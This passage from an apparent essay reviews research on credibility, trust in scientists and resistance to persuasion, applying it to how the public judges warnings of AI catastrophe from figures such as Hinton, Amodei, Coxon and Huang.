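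Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that people judge warmth before competence. An animal that meets another must work out immediately whether the other means harm, and then whether it can do any. Competence increases the good or harm that can come from someone's intentions. The students who priced used cars in Birnbaum and Stegner's experiment reasoned similarly, since friendship with the seller reduced an expert's influence more than an ordinary driver's.

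Judging intentions "before" ability could mean judging them sooner or treating them as more important. For warnings about AI, it is more useful to ask whether doubts about a speaker's intentions outweigh a high opinion of his ability. Which judgment comes first hardly matters, because anyone who watches a whole interview with Hinton has time to make both.

The model also combines friendliness and honesty in a single dimension. The Yale group used "trustworthiness" to mean only honesty, and other researchers count goodwill as a separate factor. An engineer can be unfriendly but honest, so a finding that people see engineers as cold doesn't show that people expect them to lie.

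### Are scientists respected but not trusted?

Fiske and Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, applied the model to scientists. They asked American adults online to list common jobs, then had a second group rate people in the 42 jobs listed most often. Scientists, researchers and engineers fell into the competent but cold group, along with lawyers and chief executives. Teachers and professors seemed much more trustworthy, according to SciComm Bites' summary of the study, *Scientists Are Respected but Not Trusted*. Hinton might therefore make a better impression as a retired professor than as a scientist who used to work for Google, although the participants rated job titles, not people they had seen or heard.

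A third group rated the motives of climate scientists. Their average distrust was only 2.16 on a five-point scale. The only suspicion that scored above the midpoint was that climate scientists want research funding. Participants readily believed that the scientists also want to educate the public, protect the environment and benefit humanity.

In a talk described in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative*, Fiske summed up the public's view of scientists as "Our intentions are not necessarily trusted". The ratings of climate scientists support a milder conclusion, since participants suspected them of one self-interested motive but mostly trusted them anyway.

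A much larger survey, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede et al., 2025), found the same gap between ability and intentions. Between November 2022 and August 2023, 71,922 people rated scientists from 1 to 5 on twelve items, such as from "very dishonest" to "very honest". Scientists averaged 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for benevolence (concern for other people) and 3.33 for openness to others' views.

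Few respondents thought badly of scientists on any of these measures. While 78% considered scientists qualified, 57% considered most of them honest, 31% chose the midpoint on honesty, and only 11% called most of them dishonest. So the lower score for integrity reflects uncertainty more than hostility. Average trust was not low in any country. Comparisons between countries are less reliable, because tests of the questionnaire could not confirm that people in different countries used the scale in the same way.

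### Honesty matters more than friendliness

Even if scientists are seen as lacking warmth, *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* (Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that seeming friendlier would help much. The paper splits warmth into morality (being just and fair) and warmth in a narrower sense (being caring and friendly), and splits competence into ability and assertiveness. These four dimensions fitted people's ratings far better than the original two.

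The 2,780 American participants each rated four randomly chosen types of scientist, so about 250 people rated each type. The list didn't include AI researchers. Computer scientists, the closest match, ranked tenth of 45 for competence and second to last for warmth. The table compares them with four other occupations on seven-point scales.

| Occupation | Competence | Morality | Warmth | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
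| Computer scientist | 6.26 | 5.24 | 4.08 | 5.05 |
| Climatologist | 5.77 | 5.44 | 5.15 | 5.04 |
| Mathematician | 6.33 | 5.48 | 4.22 | 5.27 |
| Psychologist | 5.76 | 5.56 | 5.48 | 4.89 |
| Political scientist | 5.26 | 4.30 | 4.10 | 3.71 |

Participants rated climatologists more than a point warmer than computer scientists but trusted the two equally. They trusted mathematicians more than psychologists, even though they saw mathematicians as cold and psychologists as warm. They trusted political scientists least of all 45 types of scientists, rating them about as cold as computer scientists but much less moral.

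Gligorić and colleagues also compared participants who rated the same type of scientist. With the other ratings held constant, those who rated a type one standard deviation higher on morality trusted it 0.44 standard deviations more. The figure was 0.19 for competence, 0.08 for warmth and 0.05 for assertiveness. The pattern was the same without the adjective "trustworthy", which was part of the morality scale and could have produced much of this link by itself.

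Morality had a smaller advantage when participants imagined that they had to solve a national problem and divided 100 points of influence among a type of scientist, politicians, citizens, friends, family and others. It predicted the scientists' share slightly better than competence did (0.14 against 0.10), and warmth didn't detectably predict it. Participants had rated morality and trust on similar scales, one soon after the other, which may have exaggerated the connection between them. The study also can't show that perceived morality causes trust, since people may think better of scientists they already trust.

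People give a different answer when researchers ask directly why they trust scientists. In the German surveys that *An anchor in troubled times* reports, 71% agreed in November 2020 that they trusted scientists because scientists are experts, while only 45% agreed that it was because scientists' research is in the public interest.

The two findings are compatible. If nearly everyone thinks scientists are competent, competence may be the main reason people trust them and still explain little about why some people trust them less than others.

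The link between perceived morality and trust was strongest for scientists who work on disputed subjects, such as climatologists. If that pattern extends to AI, perceived honesty and fairness should matter more to trust in people who warn of catastrophe than to trust in most scientists.

### How Americans see AI scientists

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania that used a nationally representative panel of American adults. Its surveys covered climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538 people), and AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716 people).

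Respondents answered 13 questions about scientists, which the researchers grouped into five scales. Credibility includes competence and trustworthiness. Prudence includes whether scientists avoid causing unintended consequences, and unbiasedness is about whether their own biases affect their conclusions. Self-correction covers catching mistakes and preventing fraud, and benefit covers what their work does for the country and for the respondent. The table gives the average answers from 1 to 5, with higher numbers more favorable to the scientists. A low score for unintended consequences therefore means respondents think scientists cause many.

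| Question | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Feel superior to others | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Biased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Overcome bias | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
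| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Take responsibility | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| Prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

AI scientists had the lowest overall score in both years. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to doubts about their prudence, specifically the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. AI scientists' lowest score was on that question, but scientists in general also scored fairly low on it. The two groups differed most on trustworthiness, by 0.59 points, compared with 0.52 for unintended consequences and only 0.26 for competence.

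Americans therefore seem to doubt AI scientists' intentions more than their ability, though their trustworthiness score of 2.97 is almost exactly neutral. The doubts are also fairly specific, since AI scientists scored nearly as well as other scientists for preventing fraud, and slightly better than climate scientists for doing work that benefits the respondent.

The ratings did not change significantly overall between 2024 and 2025, even though more Americans became familiar with AI by using products such as ChatGPT.

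Liberals and conservatives differed little in their ratings of AI scientists. The gap was 0.28 points in 2025, down from 0.48 the year before, whereas liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. Political ideology explained 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. This fits the cultural cognition thesis if AI had not yet become a sign of which political side people are on. Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not been politicized, "at least not yet".

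Nobody in the study read a warning. When asked about AI scientists, some respondents may have thought of Hinton, and others of engineers at OpenAI or nobody in particular. Even on a simpler policy question, these ratings only weakly predicted people's opinions. In 2025 the five scales and political ideology together explained about 20% of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research, compared with 46% for science in general.

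### Companies, governments and universities

Polls about companies and governments usually ask whether people trust them to handle AI well. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Pew asked AI experts the same questions that year, and 55% had little or no confidence in companies and 53% in the government, so ignorance of the industry can't fully explain the public's distrust.

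In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various groups to develop AI in the public's interest. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and 44% had at least that much in technology companies. The gap was small, but the survey came more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

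These questions measure social trust in those who manage AI, not the credibility of what they say about it. The public relations firm Edelman came closer to measuring credibility in a survey of 28 countries published in January 2024, which asked whom people trust to tell the truth about new technologies. It found that 74% of respondents trusted scientists, and the same share trusted "someone like me". Many people may therefore find a friend who shares Hinton's warning as credible as a scientist, even though the friend knows far less.

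All these polls predate Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow the industry down. Those events could have made people in the industry seem more honest for admitting to a danger, or more reckless for having helped create it.

### How distrust can raise concern and weaken a warning

People who think AI companies are careless have reason to fear what those companies build. If they also think the companies are dishonest, they have reason to disbelieve a company leader who warns them. The same low opinion of the industry could make people more worried about AI and less responsive to Amodei's warnings.

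The Annenberg survey contains both kinds of distrust. A respondent who says AI scientists cause unintended consequences agrees with part of what Hinton and Bengio say. That answer lowers the group's score, but it doesn't make a warning from one of its members less believable. A respondent who says AI scientists are untrustworthy may well reject the warning. Averaging the two answers into one score hides this difference.

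Bayes' rule shows how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose a woman trusts the AI industry and thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. She believes Amodei would be four times as likely to warn if the danger were real as if it were not, so his warning raises her estimate to about 17%. Her neighbor distrusts the industry and puts the chance at 15% because he thinks the companies are reckless. He believes Amodei would be only 1.25 times as likely to warn if the danger were real, so the warning raises his estimate to about 18%.

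They end up about equally worried, but the warning changed her opinion by 12 percentage points and his by 3. An experimenter who measured only the change would conclude that distrust had made the warning fail, while a pollster who measured only their final opinions would conclude that it made no difference.

In September 2026, 63% of Americans told Politico that there was a real risk of AI destroying humanity, but they did not necessarily believe the people warning them. Hinton or Coxon may have persuaded some of them, and others may have reached the same opinion because they dislike technology companies.

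The effect of distrust also depends on whom people distrust. If they distrust companies but regard Hinton and Bengio as independent, that distrust adds to their fear of AI without making the two academics less credible. The academics share the companies' poor reputation if people see everyone who works on AI as one group. Both are known for helping to create the technology, so some listeners may not see them as outsiders.

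An experiment could separate the two kinds of distrust. Some participants would read about an AI company that ignored its own safety rules, others about one that lied to its investors, and the rest about an unrelated subject. All would then read the same warning from the company's chief executive. Researchers would ask participants how likely they think a catastrophe is before the first article, after it, and again after the warning. If the account above is right, reading about ignored safety rules should make people more worried even before they read the warning, and reading about the lies should make the warning less persuasive.

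## Does a stake in the outcome discredit a warning?

Surveys measure how much people distrust AI scientists or AI companies in general, but a listener may also have a reason to doubt a particular speaker, such as Amodei's stake in Anthropic or Huang's in Nvidia. Experiments suggest that a stake damages a speaker's credibility most when he takes the position it would lead people to expect, and that he can gain credibility by arguing against his apparent interest. These findings are hard to apply to AI because people disagree about which position would serve most of the speakers' interests.

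### Expected and unexpected positions

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed that a message's persuasiveness depends on why listeners think the speaker gave it. Before a speech, listeners use what they know about the speaker and the occasion to predict which side he will take. Afterwards, they attribute his position to his background, pressure from the situation, or the facts. They have less reason to think the facts led him there if he takes the side they predicted, because his background or the pressure already explains it. If he takes the opposite side, the facts are the most likely explanation left.

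Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two suspicions a listener can have about a speaker. Knowledge bias is the suspicion that the speaker's background has given him a one-sided view of the facts. A listener might suspect it of a researcher who has spent ten years at an AI safety organization where nearly everyone fears AI. Reporting bias is the suspicion that the speaker is unwilling to say what he really believes. A listener might suspect it of an engineer who calls his company's new model safe while his boss is in the room. The engineer could answer the suspicion by repeating the claim after leaving the company. Resigning would not answer the suspicion about the safety researcher, because he would still have learned most of what he knows from people who fear AI.

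*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes how Wood, Eagly and Chaiken tested the idea. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The description was balanced enough to leave participants neutral. They then received a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always argued for protecting the river.

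The experimenters varied knowledge bias by linking the lawyer's past either to environmental groups or to industry. They varied reporting bias by saying he was speaking either to environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism, or to the company's workers. Participants thought the lawyer with the environmental past was sincere, but that his background had distorted his view. They thought he was less sincere when he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear. Either suspicion made him less persuasive than when his speech contradicted his background or his audience's views.

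Even a speaker whom people have good reason to distrust can persuade them by taking an unexpected position. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed this in 1966 using a newspaper interview with a convicted criminal, Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano. Napolitano persuaded almost nobody when he argued for more lenient courts, but he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for tougher ones. His record was the same in both versions, so a model based only on the speaker's general expertise and honesty can't explain the difference.

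Wood lists about ten studies with results like these, but also some exceptions. In 1968, Gary Koeske and William Crano compared a speaker who took the expected side with one participants had no expectations about. The predictable speaker lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive. If that is typical, listeners reward surprising speakers more than they punish predictable ones, and Huang's dismissal of the danger may persuade people about as well as a stranger's would.

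Surprise may also stop helping when a position is too extreme. Wood argued that if a claim is very far from what listeners already believe, they may doubt that the facts could have led anyone to it and look for another explanation. Both options for the polluted river were reasonable, but someone who finds human extinction absurd may hear an executive predict it and conclude that the executive is confused or wants something.

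An unexpected position can also change how closely people examine the arguments for it. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) describe two opposite effects. People may take a speaker's unexpected position as a sign that he is right and not check his reasons, although people who enjoy thinking check them anyway. But surprise can also make people pay more attention, which helps a speaker with strong arguments and hurts one with weak arguments. People may therefore listen more closely to a chief executive who says that his industry's products could kill everyone than to a campaigner who says the same, but this attention would hurt the executive if his arguments were weak.

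### Honest but biased

People can consider a source biased without considering it dishonest, as Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty showed in a 2020 paper, "When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion". In one of their scenarios, an aid worker recommends sending Ebola relief to a region where he once served in the Peace Corps. Participants could regard him as honest and knowledgeable and still think his attachment to the region had skewed his judgment, and this made him less credible. Wallace and her colleagues concluded that bias affects credibility separately from expertise and trustworthiness.

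This is close to what Eagly, Wood and Chaiken called knowledge bias, since their participants also thought the environmentalist lawyer was sincere. Birnbaum and Stegner also included a correction for bias in their used-car model, but they used it in place of trustworthiness, whereas Wallace and her colleagues measured both bias and trustworthiness.

The distinction between bias and dishonesty matters when a speaker changes his mind. In a second 2020 paper, Wallace, Wegener and Petty argued that people expect a biased source to keep taking the same side, because the bias persists. A change of position therefore surprises them, and they may attribute it to strong new evidence. A dishonest source might say whatever suits him at the time, so a change is less surprising and less informative. If LeCun, after years of dismissing the danger, announced that he now feared extinction, people who had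 thought him honest but biased would have a good reason to worry, while those who had thought him dishonest might only wonder what he hoped to gain.

Listeners who know about a speaker's stake may still not allow enough for it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and participants did not lower their guesses enough to compensate, even though they knew which way to correct.

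### Warning about AI while building it

Executives who warn about AI also face the objection that they are helping to create the danger. The closest research concerns climate scientists who use a lot of energy. In a 2016 paper, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber surveyed about 3,000 Americans. Each participant read about a climate researcher who advised people to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transportation, and about the researcher's own habits. On a scale from −1 to 1, credibility averaged 0.55 when the researcher used little energy at home and 0.00 when the researcher used a lot. Attari said in *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (Indiana University, 2016) that climate researchers, including herself and her co-authors, should cut their own emissions.

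In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) tested whether the researcher's habits also affect support for his policies. The 3,646 participants read about a talk in which a distinguished researcher recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When someone in the audience asked how much energy he used at home, he either admitted to a large house with a high energy bill or described a modest house with efficient appliances.

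His credibility was 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one. Support for his policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the policies. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the drop was only 0.07 and could easily be due to chance. The published standard errors imply that the large house lowered his credibility by about one standard deviation, but lowered support for a typical policy by only about 0.23 standard deviations.

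The measure of credibility also exaggerates the damage. Two of its six items asked whether the researcher's behavior was consistent with his advice and whether he had good reasons for it. A participant could change from "agree" to "disagree" on only those two items without doubting anything the researcher said about the climate. That change would lower the score by 0.33, which is three quarters of the observed gap.

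Attari and colleagues emphasize a stronger pattern in their data. Of the 81 participants who rated the carbon tax advocate's credibility above 0.75, 69 supported the tax, compared with 4 of the 34 who rated it below −0.50. But participants stated their opinion of the policy before they rated him, and people who dislike carbon taxes may think less of anyone who proposes one. The difference of 0.2 points is a better guide to how much damage hypocrisy does, because the experimenters assigned the houses at random.

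The account by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken doesn't easily explain these results. A man with a large house and a high energy bill would pay more than most under a carbon tax, so by their reasoning listeners should conclude that only the facts could have led him to recommend one. Participants seem instead to have taken his energy use as a sign that he didn't mean what he said. Listeners apparently consider both what a speaker would lose if people took his advice and whether he behaves as if he believed it.

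These two tests give different results for Amodei. Speed limits on self-improvement would bind his own company, which is evidence of his sincerity, but Anthropic keeps building more capable models, which is evidence against it. Anthropic has long argued that others will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have companies at the front that take the danger seriously. A listener who accepts this argument will think he has good reasons for his behavior and may see no contradiction. The parallel with climate is also imperfect, because one researcher's heating bill makes almost no difference to the climate and matters only as evidence about him, whereas Anthropic's models could add to the danger Amodei describes.

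Hypocrites can regain credibility by changing their behavior. In a second experiment, with 1,772 participants, Attari and colleagues described researchers who had given up frequent flying or wasteful homes. Participants rated them about as credible as the low-energy researchers in the 2016 study, even when the reform was partial, such as cutting air travel to two trips a year. Audiences may similarly forgive Hinton his decades of work on neural networks now that he has left the industry. But the climate researchers' reforms reduced the harm they were doing, whereas Hinton's methods remained in use after he resigned.

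### Does taking sides cost scientists credibility?

Academics usually have no product to protect, but many now campaign for particular laws. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, separates two fears about this. The public might stop believing a scientist who campaigns, or colleagues might doubt the scientist's ability to do objective work.

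The public seems fairly tolerant of advocacy by scientists. In a 2017 experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University, more than 1,200 participants each read one of six Facebook posts by a fictional scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and then rated his credibility. According to E Magazine's *Why Scientists Should Speak Out*, Wilson reported in the mildest post that carbon dioxide levels were rising. In others he urged action without naming a policy, called for limits on emissions from coal plants, or called for more nuclear power.

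Only the call for nuclear power hurt his credibility, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes the loss as slight. Kotcher and colleagues concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. The 2019 experiment on energy use had similar results. Recommending nuclear power or a stable population lowered the researcher's credibility by 0.07 and 0.06 points, respectively, compared with 0.42 for having a house that used a lot of energy.

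Readers may have objected to nuclear power because it is controversial. IFLScience's *Scientists Shouldn’t Be Too Scared Of The Public When Discussing Climate Change* quotes another explanation from the paper, that people who wrongly believe nuclear power is a major cause of climate change could reasonably think Wilson didn't know his subject. They would then be doubting his expertise rather than his impartiality. Either explanation suggests that an AI scientist risks little by asking for safety tests and more by asking for something many people find wrong or baffling, such as Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centers. But each participant read only one post by a stranger, which is weak evidence of how people would judge a scientist who has campaigned for years.

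Scientists can also declare their values openly, so that nobody suspects a hidden motive. Two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that doing so may lower their credibility. The effect depended partly on whether participants shared the scientist's values, whether the scientist was assessing evidence or recommending a policy, and whether the conclusions went against those values. Bengio could say, for instance, that he spent his career hoping for intelligent machines and now fears them, so that listeners know his conclusion is not the one he wanted.

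Taking a public stand may also fail to persuade people. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, told 2,856 Americans about an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a protest. They had predicted that the scientist's stand would reduce support for oil and gas drilling, but it did not.

### Where the AI messengers' interests lie

The experimenters gave the lawyer running for mayor a single background and a single audience, and told participants about both. People who warn about AI, or who dismiss the warnings, usually have several interests, and listeners have to guess which one matters.

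A company leader's stake in the outcome can make a warning more or less credible, depending on what the listener thinks the leader gains by giving it. One listener might expect Amodei to play down the danger, just as car makers don't advertise crashes, and be impressed when he doesn't. Another might think that talk of danger advertises how powerful his product is, or helps him get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Suppose the first listener thinks Amodei would warn with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not, while the second thinks 0.9 and 0.6. The likelihood ratios are 10 and 1.5, so if both listeners initially give the danger a 5% probability, the same warning raises the first's estimate to about 34% and the second's to about 7%.

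Listeners can also trust some parts of what Amodei says more than others. His call for speed limits could cost Anthropic money, but his view that a pause is undesirable suits a company with a product to sell. Someone could reasonably take his warning seriously and discount his opinion of a pause. Warnings from AI executives may also become less persuasive as they become less surprising. The heads of the top laboratories signed the extinction statement in 2023 and some have kept warning since, so many people may now expect an AI executive to sound alarmed. An executive who said the danger had turned out to be small might be more surprising today, though he would also have an obvious motive for saying so.

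An employee who resigns and gives up stock removes much of the suspicion of reporting bias. Coxon no longer has an employer to please, and he lost his Anthropic stock by leaving. That is evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right. He formed his views at two companies where, by his own account, people believe that AI could kill everyone. A listener can therefore still suspect knowledge bias and think that he absorbed his colleagues' beliefs, whatever he gave up by leaving.

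His promise to give the value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organizations doesn't show what his motives are either, since it left him with less to gain personally but made him a funder of the cause. He has also become famous, and listeners who think a 27-year-old would give up stock for 115 million views will conclude that he gained more than he sacrificed.

Hinton is the best-known academic who changed his mind. He used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and said in 2023 that he no longer did. He also said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company, which is almost a textbook answer to a charge of reporting bias. If people expect a scientist to favor his own life's work, the research on changes of position predicts that his alarm will carry extra weight.

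But that works only for listeners who know his earlier views. Many people first heard of Hinton as a man who warns about AI, so they expect further warnings from him. A skeptic can also argue that he has an interest in the warning itself, because his invention is more important if it might end humanity. Hinton has no company to promote, but he has a place in history, and it is hard to say whether a warning improves it.

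Safety organizations are in nearly the opposite position, since people expect them to warn. Their donors give because they believe in the danger, so an organization that announced it had found none might lose its income. Its staff probably feared AI before they applied. A listener can therefore suspect both reporting bias and knowledge bias. Another listener may compare the organization to *Consumer Reports*, since both study products they don't sell. Participants in the answering machine experiment found *Consumer Reports* more credible than a store's brochure. Many safety researchers could also earn far more at an AI company, which makes it less likely that they warn for the money.

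The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would be more credible if more people knew its history. Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000, under another name, to bring about superhuman AI sooner, and only later decided that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous. An organization like this could now gain more credibility by reassuring people than by issuing another warning. If it reported that a new model had passed a test it had expected the model to fail, listeners could not easily attribute the report to its funding, and might take its next warning more seriously.

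Huang seems to have a clear interest in dismissing warnings of AI catastrophe, since Nvidia earns most of its revenue from data centers. But fear of falling behind in a dangerous technology might lead governments to buy more chips, in which case his dismissals would cost Nvidia sales. A listener may also think that he knows better than most what the hardware can do, and that he got rich from AI because he understood it early. A skeptic could reply that he has spent three decades looking at computing as a seller.

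Distrusting Huang is not a reason to believe Hinton. If Huang would have denied the danger whether or not it was real, his denial should not change how worried a listener is.

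## Is attacking the messenger a defence or a fair criticism?

A listener who calls Amodei's warning a marketing stunt may have noticed a real conflict of interest, or may be looking for a reason not to be frightened. Persuasion researchers use the term "source derogation" for resisting a message by attacking or dismissing whoever sent it. But a frightened person can still be right that a messenger is lying, so we can't tell from the motive for an attack whether the accusation is true or whether it is relevant to the warning.

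### Derogation and other ways of resisting

Early researchers treated derogation as a tactic that one speaker uses against another. Wright (1973), in *The Cognitive Processes Mediating Acceptance of Advertising*, helped shift attention to the audience by measuring the thoughts people have in response to an ad. He saw derogation as a substitute for arguing back, and an easier one, because a listener has to consider only who is speaking.

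Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, sort the ways people resist persuasion into four groups. People can avoid a message. They can contest it by challenging its content, its source or the tactics it uses. They can process it in a biased way, as when a smoker decides that lung cancer doesn't run in his family. They can also strengthen their own position, for example by recalling their reasons for it or talking to people who agree.

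Fransen and colleagues expect people to contest a message mainly when they fear deception, and to use the last two methods when they are reluctant to change their minds. If so, many of the people who attack Amodei's motives do it because they don't want to be fooled. But Fransen and colleagues were only proposing this, and they knew of no study that had tested which motives go with which methods.

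People don't like to admit to derogation, or attacking the source of a message. Jacks and Cameron (2003) asked participants how they would defend their views on abortion or the death penalty. Participants rated derogation among the things they were least likely to do and considered it fairly ineffective. Those who cared most about making a good impression were especially averse to it. But when other participants received a message about the death penalty, derogation was one of the common responses. It did little to protect their opinions, whereas arguing against the content worked best.

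Cameron, Jacks and O’Brien (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*, randomly assigned responses to 72 students who favored the death penalty. The students heard a four-minute speech against it by a man introduced as a sociology professor, then copied out four sentences, supposedly as handwriting samples for research on lie detection. Students who copied neutral sentences moved 3.43 points toward the speaker's position on a nine-point scale. Those who copied insults to the speaker moved 2.37 points, those who copied reasons for keeping the death penalty moved 1.61, and those who copied expressions of annoyance moved 0.89.

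The insults may have helped a little, but with about a dozen students in each group, the one-point difference could be chance. The students also had little reason to believe the insults, which described the professor as stupid and ignorant. In another group that heard the speech and wrote down their own thoughts, only 9% criticized the speaker, while 88% gave reasons for their existing view.

Derogating a source may also leave people less sure of their opinions than arguing against the message would. In two other experiments, people who argued against a message became more certain of their original opinion if its source was an expert, but not if the source lacked expertise. Someone who thinks he has answered Hinton's argument can feel more certain because Hinton is an expert, but he loses that reason for confidence if he decides Hinton is a fool.

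### Does fear make people attack the sender?

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, partly to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. In this model, people who hear about a danger first judge how serious it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems threatening, they consider whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out, a judgement Witte calls perceived efficacy.

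People who think they can protect themselves try to control the danger, for instance by using sunscreen after a warning about skin cancer. But when a threat seems greater than their ability to deal with it, people try to control their fear instead. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) lists three ways they do this: they avoid thinking about the danger, deny it, or attack the sender by deciding that someone is trying to manipulate them.

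Warnings of AI catastrophe seem likely to produce this reaction. Witte thought people feel most threatened and least able to respond when a hazard is both dreaded and poorly understood, as with nuclear accidents. Coxon told readers in a resignation post that AI could kill them within a few years, but one reader can't do much about that. Amodei does propose a response, but only governments and companies can carry it out. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear sites after the Chernobyl disaster, in which 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

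The evidence for this part of the model is poor. Lucy Popova's 2012 review found seven studies of whether fear causes defensive reactions. Two supported the prediction, three gave mixed results and two contradicted it. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (Roberto, Zhou and Lu, 2021) reports a survey of 164 American students in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The more frightened students were no more likely to say that online information about the virus was exaggerated, but those who thought social distancing was easy and effective were less likely to say so.

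A lack of workable responses may therefore encourage people to dismiss a warning, but not necessarily because they are afraid. The dismissal could also come first, since a student who already thought the danger was exaggerated might see little point in distancing. The survey was not an ideal test, because students rated both the ease and effectiveness of distancing at about 4 out of 5, so few of them can have felt as helpless as the model requires.

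Campaigners who say that skeptics are "in denial" rely on the weakest part of the model. They are also derogating a source themselves, because they dismiss the skeptics' opinion by attributing it to a supposed motive.

### Which attacks lower belief?

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their data. In one experiment with 439 students and another with 199 American adults, participants read scientific claims that were invented or obscure. One claim, attributed to a Dr. Martinez, was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone and others with a sentence of criticism. Participants rated how much they favored each claim. The table shows how much each criticism reduced their support, as an effect size (d).

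| Criticism | Example | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed data | The study had no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fraud in this study | Investigators found that he fabricated some of the data | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Fraud in an earlier study | Investigators found fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.41 | 0.58 |
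| Poor education | His university has very low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Sloppiness | Many colleagues consider him a sloppy researcher | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The first four criticisms reduced support by similar amounts, with no statistically significant differences between them. The two attacks on competence had no reliable effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected flaws in the data to reduce support more than a conflict of interest would, because such flaws bear directly on the claim.

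Participants had no reason to want Dr. Martinez to be wrong about foot powder. Their loss of confidence therefore looks like an inference from what they had learned about him, which would be sensible under the theory of epistemic vigilance. They may have taken the inference too far, though, because a paid consultant can still run a sound study, whereas fabricated data provide no support for a claim. People in the coin-jar experiment, by contrast, discounted a paid adviser too little, so no simple rule describes how people treat conflicts of interest.

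The results for competence may depend on the wording. A degree from a weak university is a much milder charge than a finding of fraud, and an accusation that Dr. Martinez had never studied chemistry might have hurt him more. But the conflict of interest was a mild charge too, since nobody said the money had influenced him.

Participants could easily see why Dr. Martinez, a consultant for a foot powder company, would praise foot powder. A warning from Amodei, the head of an AI company, seems to go against his interest. But if people accept the charge that the warning is marketing, he too starts to look as if he has a commercial motive.

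### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics often made this charge in the autumn of 2026, in three versions. The first is that talk of extinction advertises the product's power. The second is that it distracts people from harms AI is already doing. The third is that companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals.

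Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a careful version of the first charge. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that AI companies need enormous investment, so they must persuade people that their technology is very powerful. Software that could end civilization could presumably also handle routine work such as answering emails. He accepts that the risks may be real, but says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

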